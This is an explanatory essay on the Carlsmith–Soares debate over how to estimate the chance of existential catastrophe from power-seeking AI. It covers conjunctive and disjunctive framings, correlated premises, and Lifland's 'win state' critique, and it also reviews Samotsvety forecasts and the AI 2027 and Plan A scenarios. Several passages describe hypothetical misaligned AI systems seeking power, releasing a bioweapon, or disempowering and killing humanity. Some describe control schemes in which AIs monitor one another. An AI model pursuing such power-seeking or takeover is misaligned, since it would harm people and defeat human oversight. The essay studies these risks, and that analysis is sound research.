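The easy comparison always gives consistent answers if the arithmetic is right, because each account is the negation of the other. The harder comparison can give very different answers. Suppose someone treats every claim as a coin toss and considers two lists, one of three things needed for catastrophe and one of three things needed for survival. The first list gives a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. The second gives a 12.5% chance of survival, and so an 87.5% chance of catastrophe. Both answers come from the format of the lists, so this person has learned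 nothing about AI from either. Soares feared that "which side gets the conjunctions" likewise drove Carlsmith's total.

Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the example's 22.5% for survival add up to only 27.5%, although one or the other must happen. Strictly speaking, the two figures don't contradict each other yet. Carlsmith's six premises together guarantee a catastrophe, so their product is a minimum for its probability. Survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, so their product is a maximum for the probability of survival. A 77.5% chance of catastrophe would be consistent with both.

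The conflict arises because Carlsmith thought his minimum was close to the truth. Soares wrote that Carlsmith admitted his estimates were lower bounds but seemed to feel they were "not too far off". Anyone who agrees with Carlsmith has to explain what is wrong with the 22.5%, either by arguing that the requirements are much more likely to hold than the sample figures suggest or by arguing that humanity could survive without some of them.

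### Whether survival needs all three

Carlsmith thanked Soares for the example, which he found helpful, and asked whether Soares had others. He wrote that he would like to work out a version he could endorse and the probabilities he would give it.

He mainly criticized the word "need". He thought the result would depend most on the probability that humanity needs all three things, which "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". People have some chance of surviving even if advanced AI arrives within 20 years. A research community that is not especially competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the alignment problem.

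Elsewhere in the exchange he gave more specific reasons for hope, several of which suggest that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. He expected developers to spend years working with APS systems and learning from them, with increasing help from AI tools, so much of the useful preparation could happen after the first such systems exist. He thought the picture of a "big red deploy button" was misleading, because developers would probably try systems out in limited settings, see what went wrong, and withdraw them when necessary. He also gave some probability to worlds in which AI systems simply do what their developers train them to do, where the research culture would have much less to get right. Even a kind of incompetence might help, since suspicion of new technology and overreaction to small accidents have held back nuclear power.

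Soares had answers to some of this. He considered the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot, and predicted that governments would not even stop the research most likely to cause another pandemic. He expected them to waste any warning from AI in the same way. He also thought such a warning was unlikely, because few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

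Carlsmith was also unsure what "the probability that you need all three" means in the example, a difficulty he called nitpicky. It might mean the probability that, without these three things, his own estimate of the chance of doom *should* be about 100%. But he already gave humanity a substantial chance in worlds without all three, so it was unclear what "should" could refer to. He disliked assigning probabilities to his own probabilities, such as being 50% sure that his probability for some claim is over 80%. He tentatively suggested asking how likely he would be, after some amount of further thought, to become confident that doom follows unless all three requirements hold.

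He also offered an alternative argument with only two steps. The first is that advanced AI arrives by 2070, and the second is that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are right that catastrophe is very likely if it does. Someone using this argument has to judge whom to trust instead of what survival requires. That may be a sensible way for an outsider to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but it does not help the people at the institute decide what their own estimate should be.

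### The necessity reply as a formula

A short formula, which neither man wrote down, makes Carlsmith's criticism more exact and avoids his difficulty with the word "need":

P(survival) = r × s₁ + (1 − r) × s₀

Here r is the probability that all the requirements hold, s₁ is the chance of survival if they do, and s₀ is the chance of survival if at least one fails. The formula applies the law of total probability, which splits a probability into separate cases and adds them up.

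In his example, Soares treats the product, 22.5%, as the chance of survival. This is valid if s₁ is 100%, so that the three requirements are together sufficient, and s₀ is zero, so that each is necessary. Carlsmith objects that s₀ is greater than zero. The table keeps the sample value of r and shows how the chance of survival changes with s₀.

| Chance of survival if a requirement is missing (s₀) | Calculation, with r = 22.5% and s₁ = 100% | Overall chance of survival |
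|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.225 + 0.775 × 0 | 22.5% |
| 30% | 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 | 46% |
| 94% | 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.94 | 95% |

The values of s₀ are illustrative and don't come from Soares or Carlsmith. When s₀ is 30%, the requirements still matter a great deal, but the overall chance of survival is already twice the simple product. This supports Carlsmith's point that a judgement about whether the successes are necessary can matter more than the three probabilities Soares multiplied.

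The last row shows the limit of the reply, because the sample figures yield Carlsmith's 95% only if s₀ is about 94%. Meeting all three requirements would then raise the chance of survival only from 94% to 100%, so they would hardly be requirements. Someone who defends Carlsmith's original estimate must therefore dispute the sample probabilities too, or reject the list. If s₀ is 30%, r would have to be about 93%, or about 98% for each requirement if all three are equally likely. If r is 70%, s₀ would have to be about 83%. Carlsmith never gave his own figures for the three requirements, so we don't know which position he would take.

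The formula also makes his question about meaning easier to answer. It is enough to estimate how likely people are to survive if at least one of the three things is missing, without deciding how likely it is that humanity "needs" all three. That estimate is an ordinary conditional probability, like the ones in Carlsmith's six premises. Necessity is then a matter of degree, since a requirement is close to strictly necessary if people are unlikely to survive without it.

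That estimate can't be zero for the example as Soares worded it. If APS systems do not arrive before 2070, they can't stop humanity from surviving until then, however hard alignment is and however careless the researchers are. Carlsmith gave late arrival a 35% chance. With the sample figures, there is a 1 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 55% chance that alignment is too hard or the research culture is not competent enough. If that chance is the same when the systems arrive late, those cases add 0.35 × 0.55, or about 19 percentage points, to the chance of survival. The total rises from 22.5% to about 42%, without counting any chance of surviving by luck. With Soares's own 15% for late arrival, the addition is about 8 points and the total about 31%.

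A defender of the example could fairly reply that the 2070 deadline is incidental, and that what matters is whether humanity survives advanced AI whenever it comes. But then Carlsmith's 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe must also exclude the cases where the technology arrives after 2070, which account for 35 percentage points. Without those cases, his figures give about a 92% chance. The two estimates are comparable only if they use the same deadline or make the same assumption about the technology's arrival.

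It also matters *how many* requirements are missing, which a single value of s₀ conceals. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the sample probabilities are independent. All three requirements then hold in 22.5% of cases, exactly two hold in 45%, one holds in 27.5%, and none holds in 5%. In most of the cases that fall short, humanity has all but one of the things on the list. If its chance of survival is 50% with one requirement missing, 10% with two missing and zero with all three missing, the total is

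0.225 + 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.275 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0 = 47.75%

This corresponds to an s₀ of about 33%. Anyone who wants to keep the probability of survival near 22.5% has to argue that missing a single requirement is nearly always fatal. Soares's views on time come closest to this argument, because he thought nobody could solve alignment at the last minute. His argument would be harder to make for a world with decades to prepare, an easy problem and mediocre researchers, which is close to the scenario Carlsmith raised.

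According to Rob Bensinger's summary of Soares's replies, most of Soares's hope for survival came from some surprise he had not yet thought of. Such a surprise belongs in s₀, unless it works by making one of the three requirements come true. Soares need not have thought s₀ was large, since his overall estimate of survival was low. But multiplying together a short list of requirements would leave out much of what he was hoping for.

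The simple product can also overstate the chance of survival. People could have 20 years, an easy problem and competent researchers and still fail, for instance because one reckless government deploys a system that nobody has made safe. In that case s₁ is less than 100%. With the sample figures, a change in s₁ matters less than an equal change in s₀. Lowering s₁ by ten percentage points takes 2.25 points off the chance of survival, while raising s₀ by ten adds 7.75, because at least one requirement is likely to fail.

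The same formula works for Carlsmith's six premises if catastrophe takes the place of survival. Then r is the 5.1% chance that all the premises are true, and catastrophe is certain if they are. s₀ becomes the chance of catastrophe when at least one premise is false, which covers the routes to catastrophe that the premises omit. Carlsmith allows a percentage point or two for these routes, which implies a value of about 1% to 2%. Soares objected that Carlsmith had left out routes to catastrophe, and Carlsmith objected that Soares had left out routes to survival. Both objections concern this term of the formula. Carlsmith's premises are all true in only about one case in twenty, so the term applies in the other nineteen, and even a small change in it matters. Raising it from 2% to 10% would bring his total to nearly 15%.

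By March 2022 Carlsmith had become more pessimistic, but he was still using the original layout. His talk *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* goes through the six premises and their April 2021 probabilities. In it he said he had since raised his numbers, especially for the second to fifth premises, which brought the total above 10%. He also said that his layout might be lowering the answer in the way his caution (II) describes. Raising the probabilities of the second to fifth premises by about a fifth each, to roughly 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%, would have been enough to double the product from 5% to 10%.

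## How many separate steps an argument really has

Carlsmith's general answer to Soares was that no single layout suits every argument, so he rejected any blanket rule against splitting arguments into stages. In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that arguments have a kind of "true conjunctiveness". Outcomes differ in whether they require many separate things to happen, and he held that a good formulation should reflect this accurately.

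Carlsmith's example of a truly conjunctive prediction is that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. For a prediction like this, it makes sense to estimate the probability of each part more or less independently and multiply. He thought some ordinary forecasts have the same weakness less obviously, such as an overly specific account of how a technology will develop over the next five years, from someone with no control over it. A chief executive's detailed plan for a company may have just as many parts, but the executive can push for each of them and may have been good at spotting a workable plan, so success in one part is a reason to expect success in the rest.

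Even the lightning prediction has a hidden link between its events. Carlsmith noted that if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction has some spooky foresight. Suppose, for illustration, that the lottery win has a 1 in 10 million chance and the lightning and the shark together have a 1 in a trillion chance, so the product is 1 in 10 quintillion. If there is also a 1 in a billion chance that the predictor can see the future, the whole prediction has a probability of about 1 in a billion. That is ten billion times the product, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of foresight.

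But 1 in a billion is still tiny. Even if a common cause links every step, the outcome can be very improbable because the cause itself is improbable. A critic who shows that Carlsmith's premises are linked must therefore also show that whatever links them is likely to be real.

### Turning the link into a premise

Carlsmith's rule for such cases is to make the linking factor its own premise. If Trump's chance of winning the nomination depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should have estimated how likely that was, and also included the cases where Trump wins without being one.

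In the earlier illustration with skilled and unskilled people, each of the six steps looked 60% likely, but the true probability of completing all six was 27%. About 2.6 independent steps at 60% would give the same total, because most of the uncertainty was about whether the people were skilled.

For AI, his candidates were the common causes mentioned earlier: a very fast increase in capabilities (a "fast take-off"), civilisational incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right. A fast take-off would leave people little time to learn from failures, and a concentrated one would put a single project or system far ahead of the rest. Either would make several of his later premises more likely at once. So would incompetence, since a civilisation that deploys dangerous systems carelessly will probably also respond badly when they fail. He hoped to work on versions of his argument built around factors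 like these. The factors would not be strict requirements, because catastrophe could still be fairly likely without them.

Carlsmith's two-step alternative combines the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) by 2070 with the chance that Yudkowsky and his fellow pessimists are right about what follows. Carlsmith gave no numbers for it.

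In the table's illustrative example, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 95% if the pessimists are right and 4% if they are wrong. The 65% chance that APS systems arrive is Carlsmith's estimate.

| Chance that the pessimists are right | Chance of catastrophe if the technology arrives | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 8% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% | 8.5% |
| 25% | 27% | 17% |
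| 50% | 50% | 32% |

On these assumptions, an overall estimate of 5% for catastrophe implies only about a 4% chance that the pessimists are right. That chance could be at most about 8%, even if catastrophe were impossible whenever they are wrong. Someone who gives the pessimists a one in four chance of being right therefore has to reject the 5% estimate, no matter how the six premises look individually.

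The short version also has a weakness, because people can be right about some things and wrong about others. Yudkowsky might be right that alignment is very hard and wrong about how governments will behave. "The pessimists are right" would then be several steps written as one. It would be closer to a single step if people who had foreseen surprising technical developments had also been unusually good at foreseeing political ones. Carlsmith wrote in the discussion of his draft that he would give catastrophe a higher probability if it were expected by people with an established record of predicting this broad type of event decades ahead. He evidently did not think the pessimists had such a record.

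### Links in the world and links in our uncertainty

Carlsmith doubted that the ease of alignment is connected in the world itself with when advanced AI arrives, and had the same doubt about how well civilisation responds to the problem.

One way to check whether two steps are separate is to imagine changing only one and see whether the other changes too. If a fire at a chip factory delayed AI by ten years, alignment would be as hard as before, but people would have ten more years to work on it, so the delay could change whether they solve it in time. The difficulty of alignment may therefore be separate from the timeline even if success at alignment is not.

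Another of Carlsmith's replies suggests a more direct link. He said he wouldn't be all that shocked if AGI arrived within five years, and that he was mainly thinking of worlds where scaling up systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is enough. In those worlds, developers would rely on training methods that give them little direct control over a system's objectives. The success of those methods could then explain both why AGI arrived early and why it was hard to align.

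Even without such a fact, our uncertainty about one premise can be linked to our uncertainty about another, as it is when both depend on whether we trust Yudkowsky.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they estimate the risk of an accident. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, has published guidance on what it calls state-of-knowledge correlation, also known as epistemic correlation. Suppose two pumps of the same model are in separate buildings, so that one cannot cause the other to fail. The engineers don't know how reliable the model is. They think it equally likely that both pumps have a 1% chance of failing when needed and that both have a 19% chance. The average is 10%, and multiplying 10% by 10% gives a 1% chance that both fail. But because the pumps share the same unknown failure rate, the right answer is the average of 0.01² and 0.19², which is 1.8%.

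Deng (2018) observes that a calculation from average inputs usually comes close to the average result from sampling the whole range of uncertainty, as long as the analyst ignores this kind of correlation. The pump example shows how the calculation can go wrong when the correlation is included. A link therefore affects the multiplication in the same way whether it lies in the world or only in our knowledge, but we can remove a link in our knowledge by gathering evidence. Once engineers have tested enough pumps to know the failure rate, the two failures become independent. Similarly, good independent evidence about how hard alignment is would leave much less to infer from Yudkowsky's record on timelines.

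### How short the argument can get

Carlsmith thought that even the intuitive version of the argument has at least two stages, since AI has to happen and everyone has to die as a result. Three stages seemed to him close to the minimum: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is not trivial to solve, and a failure kills everyone. He wrote that the argument basically requires all three, and that reasonable people can be unsure about each for largely unrelated reasons. He felt the same about his six premises. With only three, he wrote, the charge of "artificially" stretching the argument to lower the answer "rings false".

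An argument can have more steps than it appears to. Ben Pace, another reader of the draft, doubted the value of a six-step argument with a probability for each step. He preferred the philosopher Nick Bostrom's approach of examining a single key argument from many sides. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* can easily be read as a chain of steps too: superintelligence eventually arrives, the take-off is fast, one system gains a decisive advantage, and misaligned power-seeking follows. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell how likely he thinks the outcome is.

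A simple test of whether a step is separate is to suppose that all the earlier steps have happened and ask how likely the next step is. If it is now practically certain, it adds nothing. If it has become much more likely, something links it to the earlier steps. If its probability has hardly moved and is still well below 100%, it is separate.

Timelines and alignment are largely separate steps by this test. Someone could learn that AGI will arrive in 2030 and still have no idea whether it will do what its developers train it to do.

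Other premises have even less claim to be separate steps, at least for some people. Soares also gave quick figures for the six-premise version: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. The two 100% figures are for strong incentives and for disempowerment being a catastrophe, so for him these weren't steps at all. His figures multiply to about 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version. He took the gap as a sign that he had not fully allowed for the multi-stage fallacy. Part of the gap comes from splitting one premise in two. He gave 95% to the single premise that misaligned systems would disempower people catastrophically. Carlsmith's longer version divided this between serious failures and disempowerment, and Soares gave each part 95%, which together came to 90%.

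Those two premises also overlap by design. It is hard to see how AI systems could permanently disempower nearly everyone without doing $1 trillion of damage, so the damage is a step toward disempowerment and hardly a further requirement. Removing it from the list could change people's estimates of catastrophe, but not how likely catastrophe is. Splitting the argument into more premises doesn't seem to have lowered Carlsmith's estimate. His last three premises multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%, while he gave 20% to the one premise that replaces them in his shorter version.

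The milestone allows for a world where the damage happens and people recover. In one scenario Carlsmith described, a rogue AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon meant to kill everyone. Governments then regain control by turning off the whole internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He expected extreme worldwide backlash, research bans, and perhaps threats to bomb countries that built large computing clusters. According to Bensinger's summary, Soares agreed that this scenario might change the course of events, but thought it unlikely because it required AI capabilities to fall within a narrow range.

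A disaster that did a trillion dollars of damage and was then contained would show that the steps are separate. Smaller incidents could also provide some evidence. If AI systems often do real damage before people stop them, Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment looks more reasonable. If systems go almost directly from harmless to uncontrollable, the probability of disempowerment after a trillion dollars of damage should be close to 100%, and Soares is right to treat the damage and the disempowerment as nearly one step.

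In March 2022, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith acknowledged that the number of premises "can be arbitrary", which seems to conflict with his idea of true conjunctiveness. The two are compatible if true conjunctiveness depends on how much doubt remains at each step rather than on the number of steps. Adding a premise that is certain given the earlier ones shouldn't change the overall probability. Carlsmith wrote that dividing an argument in the right places takes "discriminating taste". That is probably true, but it gives two people with different tastes no way to settle who has divided it correctly.

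### What Soares accepted

According to Bensinger's summary of his reply, Soares agreed that some arguments have "the conjunctive nature" and others the disjunctive nature. He still thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low, partly because Carlsmith had used a disjunctive layout for survival, which is "more properly conjunctive". He said this layout would push the probability of survival much too high unless its user was very good at giving extreme conditional probabilities, and he saw no evidence of that skill in the report.

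Checking whether steps are separate matters because, when any one of several safeguards could prevent a catastrophe, each is needed only if the others have failed. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. But the failure of one may be a sign that the world is less safe than it seemed. If the second has only a 20% chance of working once the first has failed, and the third only a 5% chance once both have failed, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 62%. Ignoring a common cause therefore overstates the chance of an outcome that needs only one success, and understates it when every step must succeed.

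This bears on Carlsmith's own explanation of why he and Soares disagreed so much. He thought he put more weight than Soares on optimistic possibilities for many different variables:

- how easy alignment is
- when AI arrives
- how fast and how smoothly its capabilities increase
- whether most AI systems in use are APS systems at all
- how hard it is for one system to gain a decisive advantage
- how competent civilisation is, or how usefully overcautious
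- how well people correct mistakes
- whether some crucial part of the whole discussion is confused

He therefore gave a real chance of being false to many premises that Soares put above 90%, "and this adds up".

These reasons for hope add up fully only if they are separate. Some look separate. Whether specialised systems can do most of the work depends on technology and economics, while a government's response to an accident depends on politics. Others overlap, since a slow and smooth increase in capabilities would give people more chances to correct mistakes and make a decisive advantage harder to gain. If Carlsmith learned that take-off will be fast, he should lower several of his hopes at once. He named take-off speed as a linking factor but didn't say how far he had adjusted for it.

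Gregory Lewis, the commenter who had defended forecasting in steps, thought neither layout was obviously less likely to mislead. Whether the outcome is survival or catastrophe, people can go wrong by noticing several routes to it, finding each not too improbable, and concluding that the outcome must be very likely.

### Whether 5% is a confident estimate

Bensinger questioned the estimate on 30 April 2021, two days after Carlsmith made the draft public. He pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that there will be none. It looked to him as if the catastrophe would happen unless some exciting surprise prevented it, though he thought such surprises had a decent chance of occurring. He argued that if the claim is true, someone who studies it carefully shouldn't end up about 94% sure that it is false, and that this result would suggest a mistake in the method.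 He also asked what evidence could raise Carlsmith's estimate if the current evidence could not.

Bensinger anticipated the reply that high confidence can be reasonable. If an urn contains balls of seventeen colours, you can study it for years and still be about 95% confident that the next ball won't be magenta. Carlsmith made a similar point about a man called Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. You should give Bob's next prediction a low probability even if it is about to come true. Carlsmith took the worry about overconfidence seriously, but he said that 5% also sometimes seemed too high to him, and that only the evidence and arguments about AI could settle the right probability.

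On 1 May, before reading Carlsmith's answers, Bensinger replied to another reader that a 5% probability of disaster is as extreme as a 95% probability, because both are very confident predictions. Paul Christiano disagreed two days later. He argued that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when X is a specific event, because most things as specific as people building an AI that outmanoeuvres and permanently disempowers them don't happen. In his view, people take this one seriously only because of a particular argument, so without other evidence they have to ask how likely that argument is to be right.

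Christiano is right about events in general, but it is harder to say which outcome is the specific one here. Catastrophe is avoided in every future where advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2070, and in many others. Once such systems exist, however, survival may be quite specific too. If Soares is right, it requires people to build systems more capable than themselves, solve a difficult problem in time, and stop anyone else from making a fatal mistake. Christiano's asymmetry therefore supports a low starting estimate for catastrophe by 2070 more than it supports a low estimate *given* advanced AI, the estimate that Soares and Carlsmith mostly disagreed about.

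Christiano also thought the argument for catastrophe was brittle and conjunctive. People must be able to build such an AI by the relevant date and decide to do so, and the AI must then decide to disempower them, although people have an obvious incentive to prevent that. He allowed that a different argument might explain "in one stroke" why several of these things would happen, and said it would then be more productive to discuss that argument. This is close to Carlsmith's rule about linking factors. Christiano thought people had a very strong incentive to build powerful AI, and that nobody should be afraid to give highly probable steps a high probability, but he considered the typical view at Bensinger's institute overconfident on many of these points.

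Bensinger's own estimate also had steps. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 95% if two conditions held. The first was that the first AI systems to match top human thinkers in at least two largely unrelated sciences are about as opaque as the best systems of 2020, and the second was that nothing has already upended the world order. He thought it very likely that both would hold. His argument is conjunctive, but it gives a high probability because he had little doubt about any step.

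In a comment on 8 May, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested what else people should expect to see if doom were likely. People would chase money and power much more single-mindedly, for example by rarely taking holidays except to recover for work. They would be far worse at coordinating, so nuclear war would have broken out some time after the Second World War and planes would crash more often. The economy would reward general ability over specialisation, and universities would teach students to be more generally intelligent instead of having them choose a subject.

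Shah's examples concern whether intelligent agents seek power, whether people can coordinate to stop a danger, and whether useful AI systems will be general enough to take over. A world could easily have one of these features without the others. For instance, poor coordination would not make AI systems more inclined to seek power. This gives some reason to treat the three questions as separate, although human holidays and university courses are only loose guides to how AI systems will behave.

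## Reaching a safe state with many AI developers

Soares asked what humanity needs to survive to 2070. Lifland's version of the objection, from his 2022 review, replaces the date with a state of the world. He wanted Carlsmith to ask how likely people are to reach one where existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely and humanity is fulfilling its potential. He thought Carlsmith's premises made readers think about avoiding a bad event, which is easier to be optimistic about.

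Lifland took the idea of a win condition from strategy board games. Good players look for positions that make them confident of winning long before the game ends, such as having a set of cards that will keep earning points. The final goal he described for AI is a world where aligned APS systems fill the universe with value and there is almost no chance that anyone will create a misaligned one that ruins this.

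He thought it might also make sense to aim for a fairly stable intermediate state. In his example, which came partly from talking to Carlsmith, the major developers agree to slow down AI scaling, and aligned systems that are not APS systems police the world for dangerous APS systems. Researchers use the time to do far more alignment work, helped by these more limited systems or by whole brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of human brains.

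The world can avoid catastrophe for a while without reaching a safe state. Suppose, as an invented example, that once APS systems are possible, each year brings a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of reaching a safe state, and that both are permanent. After 20 years, there is a 26% chance that the catastrophe has happened, a 38% chance that the world is safe, and a 36% chance that neither has happened. Someone who asks only about catastrophe will report a 74% chance of success, but in almost half of those cases people are still in danger.

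If the yearly chances stay the same, every world eventually ends up either safe or ruined, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 2 / (2 + 3) = 40%. Only the ratio of the two yearly chances matters in the long run. Halving the danger to 1% a year or doubling the chance of reaching safety to 6% a year would each lower the total to 25%. Carlsmith's 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2070 includes many cases where the world is neither safe nor ruined by then, among them all those where the technology has not yet arrived.

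### Twenty developers

Lifland accepted that Carlsmith's framing "should technically be fine". The premises in Carlsmith's report cover dangerous systems no matter who deploys them. But Lifland objected that people find it very hard to account for the number of developers intuitively. He thought the premises prompt readers to imagine a particular APS system, or set of systems, and ask how likely it is to disempower humanity. However, people are safe only if *no* actor ever deploys a system that disempowers humanity.

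Suppose 20 developers can build APS systems and each has a 5% chance of a disastrous deployment. If the developers are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid disaster is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 64%. A reader who pictures only one developer will therefore underestimate the risk. To bring the overall chance down to 5%, each developer's risk would have to be about 0.26%, or 1 in 390.

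Lifland's second point was that, with this many developers, very high probabilities may be correct. Soares had argued that people avoid them because such numbers seem overconfident. If each of the 20 developers had a 20% chance of a disastrous deployment, the chance of at least one would be about 99%. Many people would hesitate to assign 99% to a premise, even though few would call 20% extreme for a single developer.

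It is hard to tell whether Carlsmith made this mistake. He gave high-impact failures a 65% chance, which is the overall risk if each of 20 independent developers has about a 5% risk. Lifland's 90% for the same premise corresponds to about 11% each. Carlsmith explicitly considered the least careful developers when he chose his number. However, the premise assumes that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 5% is fairly optimistic for a typical developer in that situation.

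The number of developers also matters for the disempowerment premise. Governments that contain one rogue system will have to do so again unless they also prevent others from building such systems later.

The 64% depends heavily on the developers being independent. They may all use similar training methods, so the same hidden flaw could affect all of them or none. In the table, the average risk stays at 5% per developer, and only how closely their failures are linked changes. All the figures are illustrative.

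| How the 20 developers' risks are linked | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Every developer has an independent 5% risk. | 64% |
| There is a 50% chance that alignment is easier and each has a 1% risk, and a 50% chance that it is harder and each has a 9% risk. | 52% |
| There is a 90% chance that each has a 1% risk, and a 10% chance that each has a 41% risk. | 26% |
| Either all of them fail or none does. | 5% |

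A common cause raised the risk in the six-step example, but here it lowers the risk. Linking the developers' failures concentrates them in fewer possible worlds, and one failure ruins a world as much as ten do. So a critic of Carlsmith who relies on strong links between his premises can't treat developers as independent without explaining why the hidden facts that connect the premises don't also connect the developers.

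Lifland has not settled how strong the link is. He later helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In a podcast interview about it, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said he was "pretty uncertain" about how correlated alignment would be across different AIs, meaning both whether their goals would be similar and whether different companies would succeed in aligning them. He had also worked on a very simple model in which the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company devotes to it and how well its leaders make decisions. Companies can differ a great deal on both, so if the model is roughly right, some could succeed at alignment while others fail.

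The number of developers can also change how risky each of them is. Lifland said a close race between companies could make them less willing to slow down, because they don't trust each other. But it would also make more AI systems available to watch for rogue ones, and reduce the danger of one company or government gaining overwhelming power.

His example of an intermediate state includes policing by aligned systems. If they stopped four out of five disastrous deployments in time, each developer's effective risk would fall from 5% to 1%, and the total risk across 20 independent developers would fall from 64% to 18%. This assumes that the policing systems can reliably stop a system that may be more capable than they are, which would be difficult without the abilities of an APS system.

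The world can also reach a safe state before most developers have had a chance to fail. Suppose the 20 developers reach the necessary capability one after another, and the world becomes safe once the fifth has deployed its system. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the world never becomes safe and the number of developers grows to 100, the chance is over 99%. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers thought the number of developers would stay fairly small, and objected to a comparison with climate change because far more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. That is a reason for hope about the first few years, but the technology could become cheaper. The risk would then depend on how many actors can build it before someone finds a way to stop them.

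### How good a state has to be

Carlsmith replied that Lifland's question was too broad. To estimate the chance of a nearly optimal future, he would have to consider misuse of aligned AI systems, mediocre futures without any obvious catastrophe, and events unrelated to AI, such as other existential risks. These were outside the scope of his report. He agreed that it was important to ask how likely the world is to reach a state where no actor will deploy APS systems that disempower humanity, and said the report could perhaps do more to emphasise that such a state is necessary.

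Lifland conceded that his framing might make the project harder and that risks unrelated to AI were outside its scope. But he maintained that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to understand which states would be stable enough to prevent them, which is a separate question from whether those states are close to optimal.

Carlsmith's objection applies to only half of what Lifland first asked for. A state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely could still be unfair, dull or badly governed. Only the added requirement that humanity is fulfilling its potential makes Lifland's target cover all the other ways the future could disappoint. Without that requirement, the two nearly agreed about what matters, though they still disagreed about which question people should start from. Lifland saw some advantages in asking about catastrophe but thought it was probably the less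 useful approach overall. He thought anyone who used it should also estimate the chance of reaching a goal state and reconcile the two answers.

The world can get to 2070 without a safe state, so Carlsmith's word "necessary" applies only over a period too long to get through by luck.

### Looking for a forecast of safety

Lifland told Carlsmith that he or his forecasting group, Samotsvety, might publish forecasts in the "win state" framing within a few months. Neither seems to have done so. Samotsvety (2022) published AI forecasts on 9 September 2022, five weeks before Carlsmith added Lifland's review to his collection, but these were about the arrival of the technology and about catastrophe. Lifland ran the survey and combined 11 forecasters' answers after removing the highest and lowest for each question.

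| Question | Combined forecast | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will misaligned AI take over by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before APS systems? | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Will transformative AI arrive by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first? | 81% | 45–99.5% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe, if AGI is developed by 2070? | 38% | 4–98% |
| Will AGI be developed in the next 20 years? | 32% | 10–70% |
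| Will AGI be developed by 2100? | 73% | 45–80% |

Subtracting the 25% from 100% leaves 75%, which is only an upper limit on the chance of reaching a safe state by 2100. That 75% also includes worlds where APS systems have not arrived by then and worlds where they have but people are still in danger.

Most of the forecasters had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. If Lifland is right that the report's layout makes people too optimistic, it could have affected their answers too. But he had expected them to be very sceptical of the risk, and almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070.

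Lifland's later work comes closer to the question he asked in 2022, but mostly through stories. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing against China, and misaligned AIs take control and kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI. Lifland told AXRP that one reason for writing the second ending was to explore what success would look like. He and his coauthors tried for some time to write a version that ended well even if a pause of two or three months was not enough to solve alignment. They could not make the necessary geopolitics seem realistic, so in the published ending the company has only a few months' lead and can't be sure that its methods have worked.

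Their difficulty is some evidence that robust safety is hard to reach, because they wanted to describe a route to it, had months to do so, and could not find one they believed. But a story has to specify one route in detail, while the chance of reaching safety is the combined probability of all routes, including those nobody has thought of.

In Plan A, the group's next scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Before its release, Lifland described it to AXRP as what the group thought would need to happen for a very high chance of things going well, "not just to scrape by". In Axios' *First look* (2026), which covered the release on 9 July 2026, Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, said that superintelligence should take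 "maybe a decade or so" to develop, not a single year.

Plan A resembles the intermediate state that Lifland described in 2022. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the two countries ban rapid improvement of AI by AI and make research at the largest computing centres public. Independently trained AIs monitor one another. Development stops in the 2030s at about the level of top human experts, and vast numbers of these expert AIs then work on alignment for as long as it takes. Relying on expert AIs is riskier than Lifland's original example, which relied on systems less dangerous than APS systems. AIs that match top experts at almost everything would very probably be APS systems, so people would have to align or control some of them before reaching the safe state.

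Kokotajlo gave the numbers closest to a forecast in Lifland's framing. The authors think there is a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world takes this route and avoids total catastrophe. The overall chance of safety could be different, since people could survive by other routes, and some futures without a total catastrophe would still be unstable.

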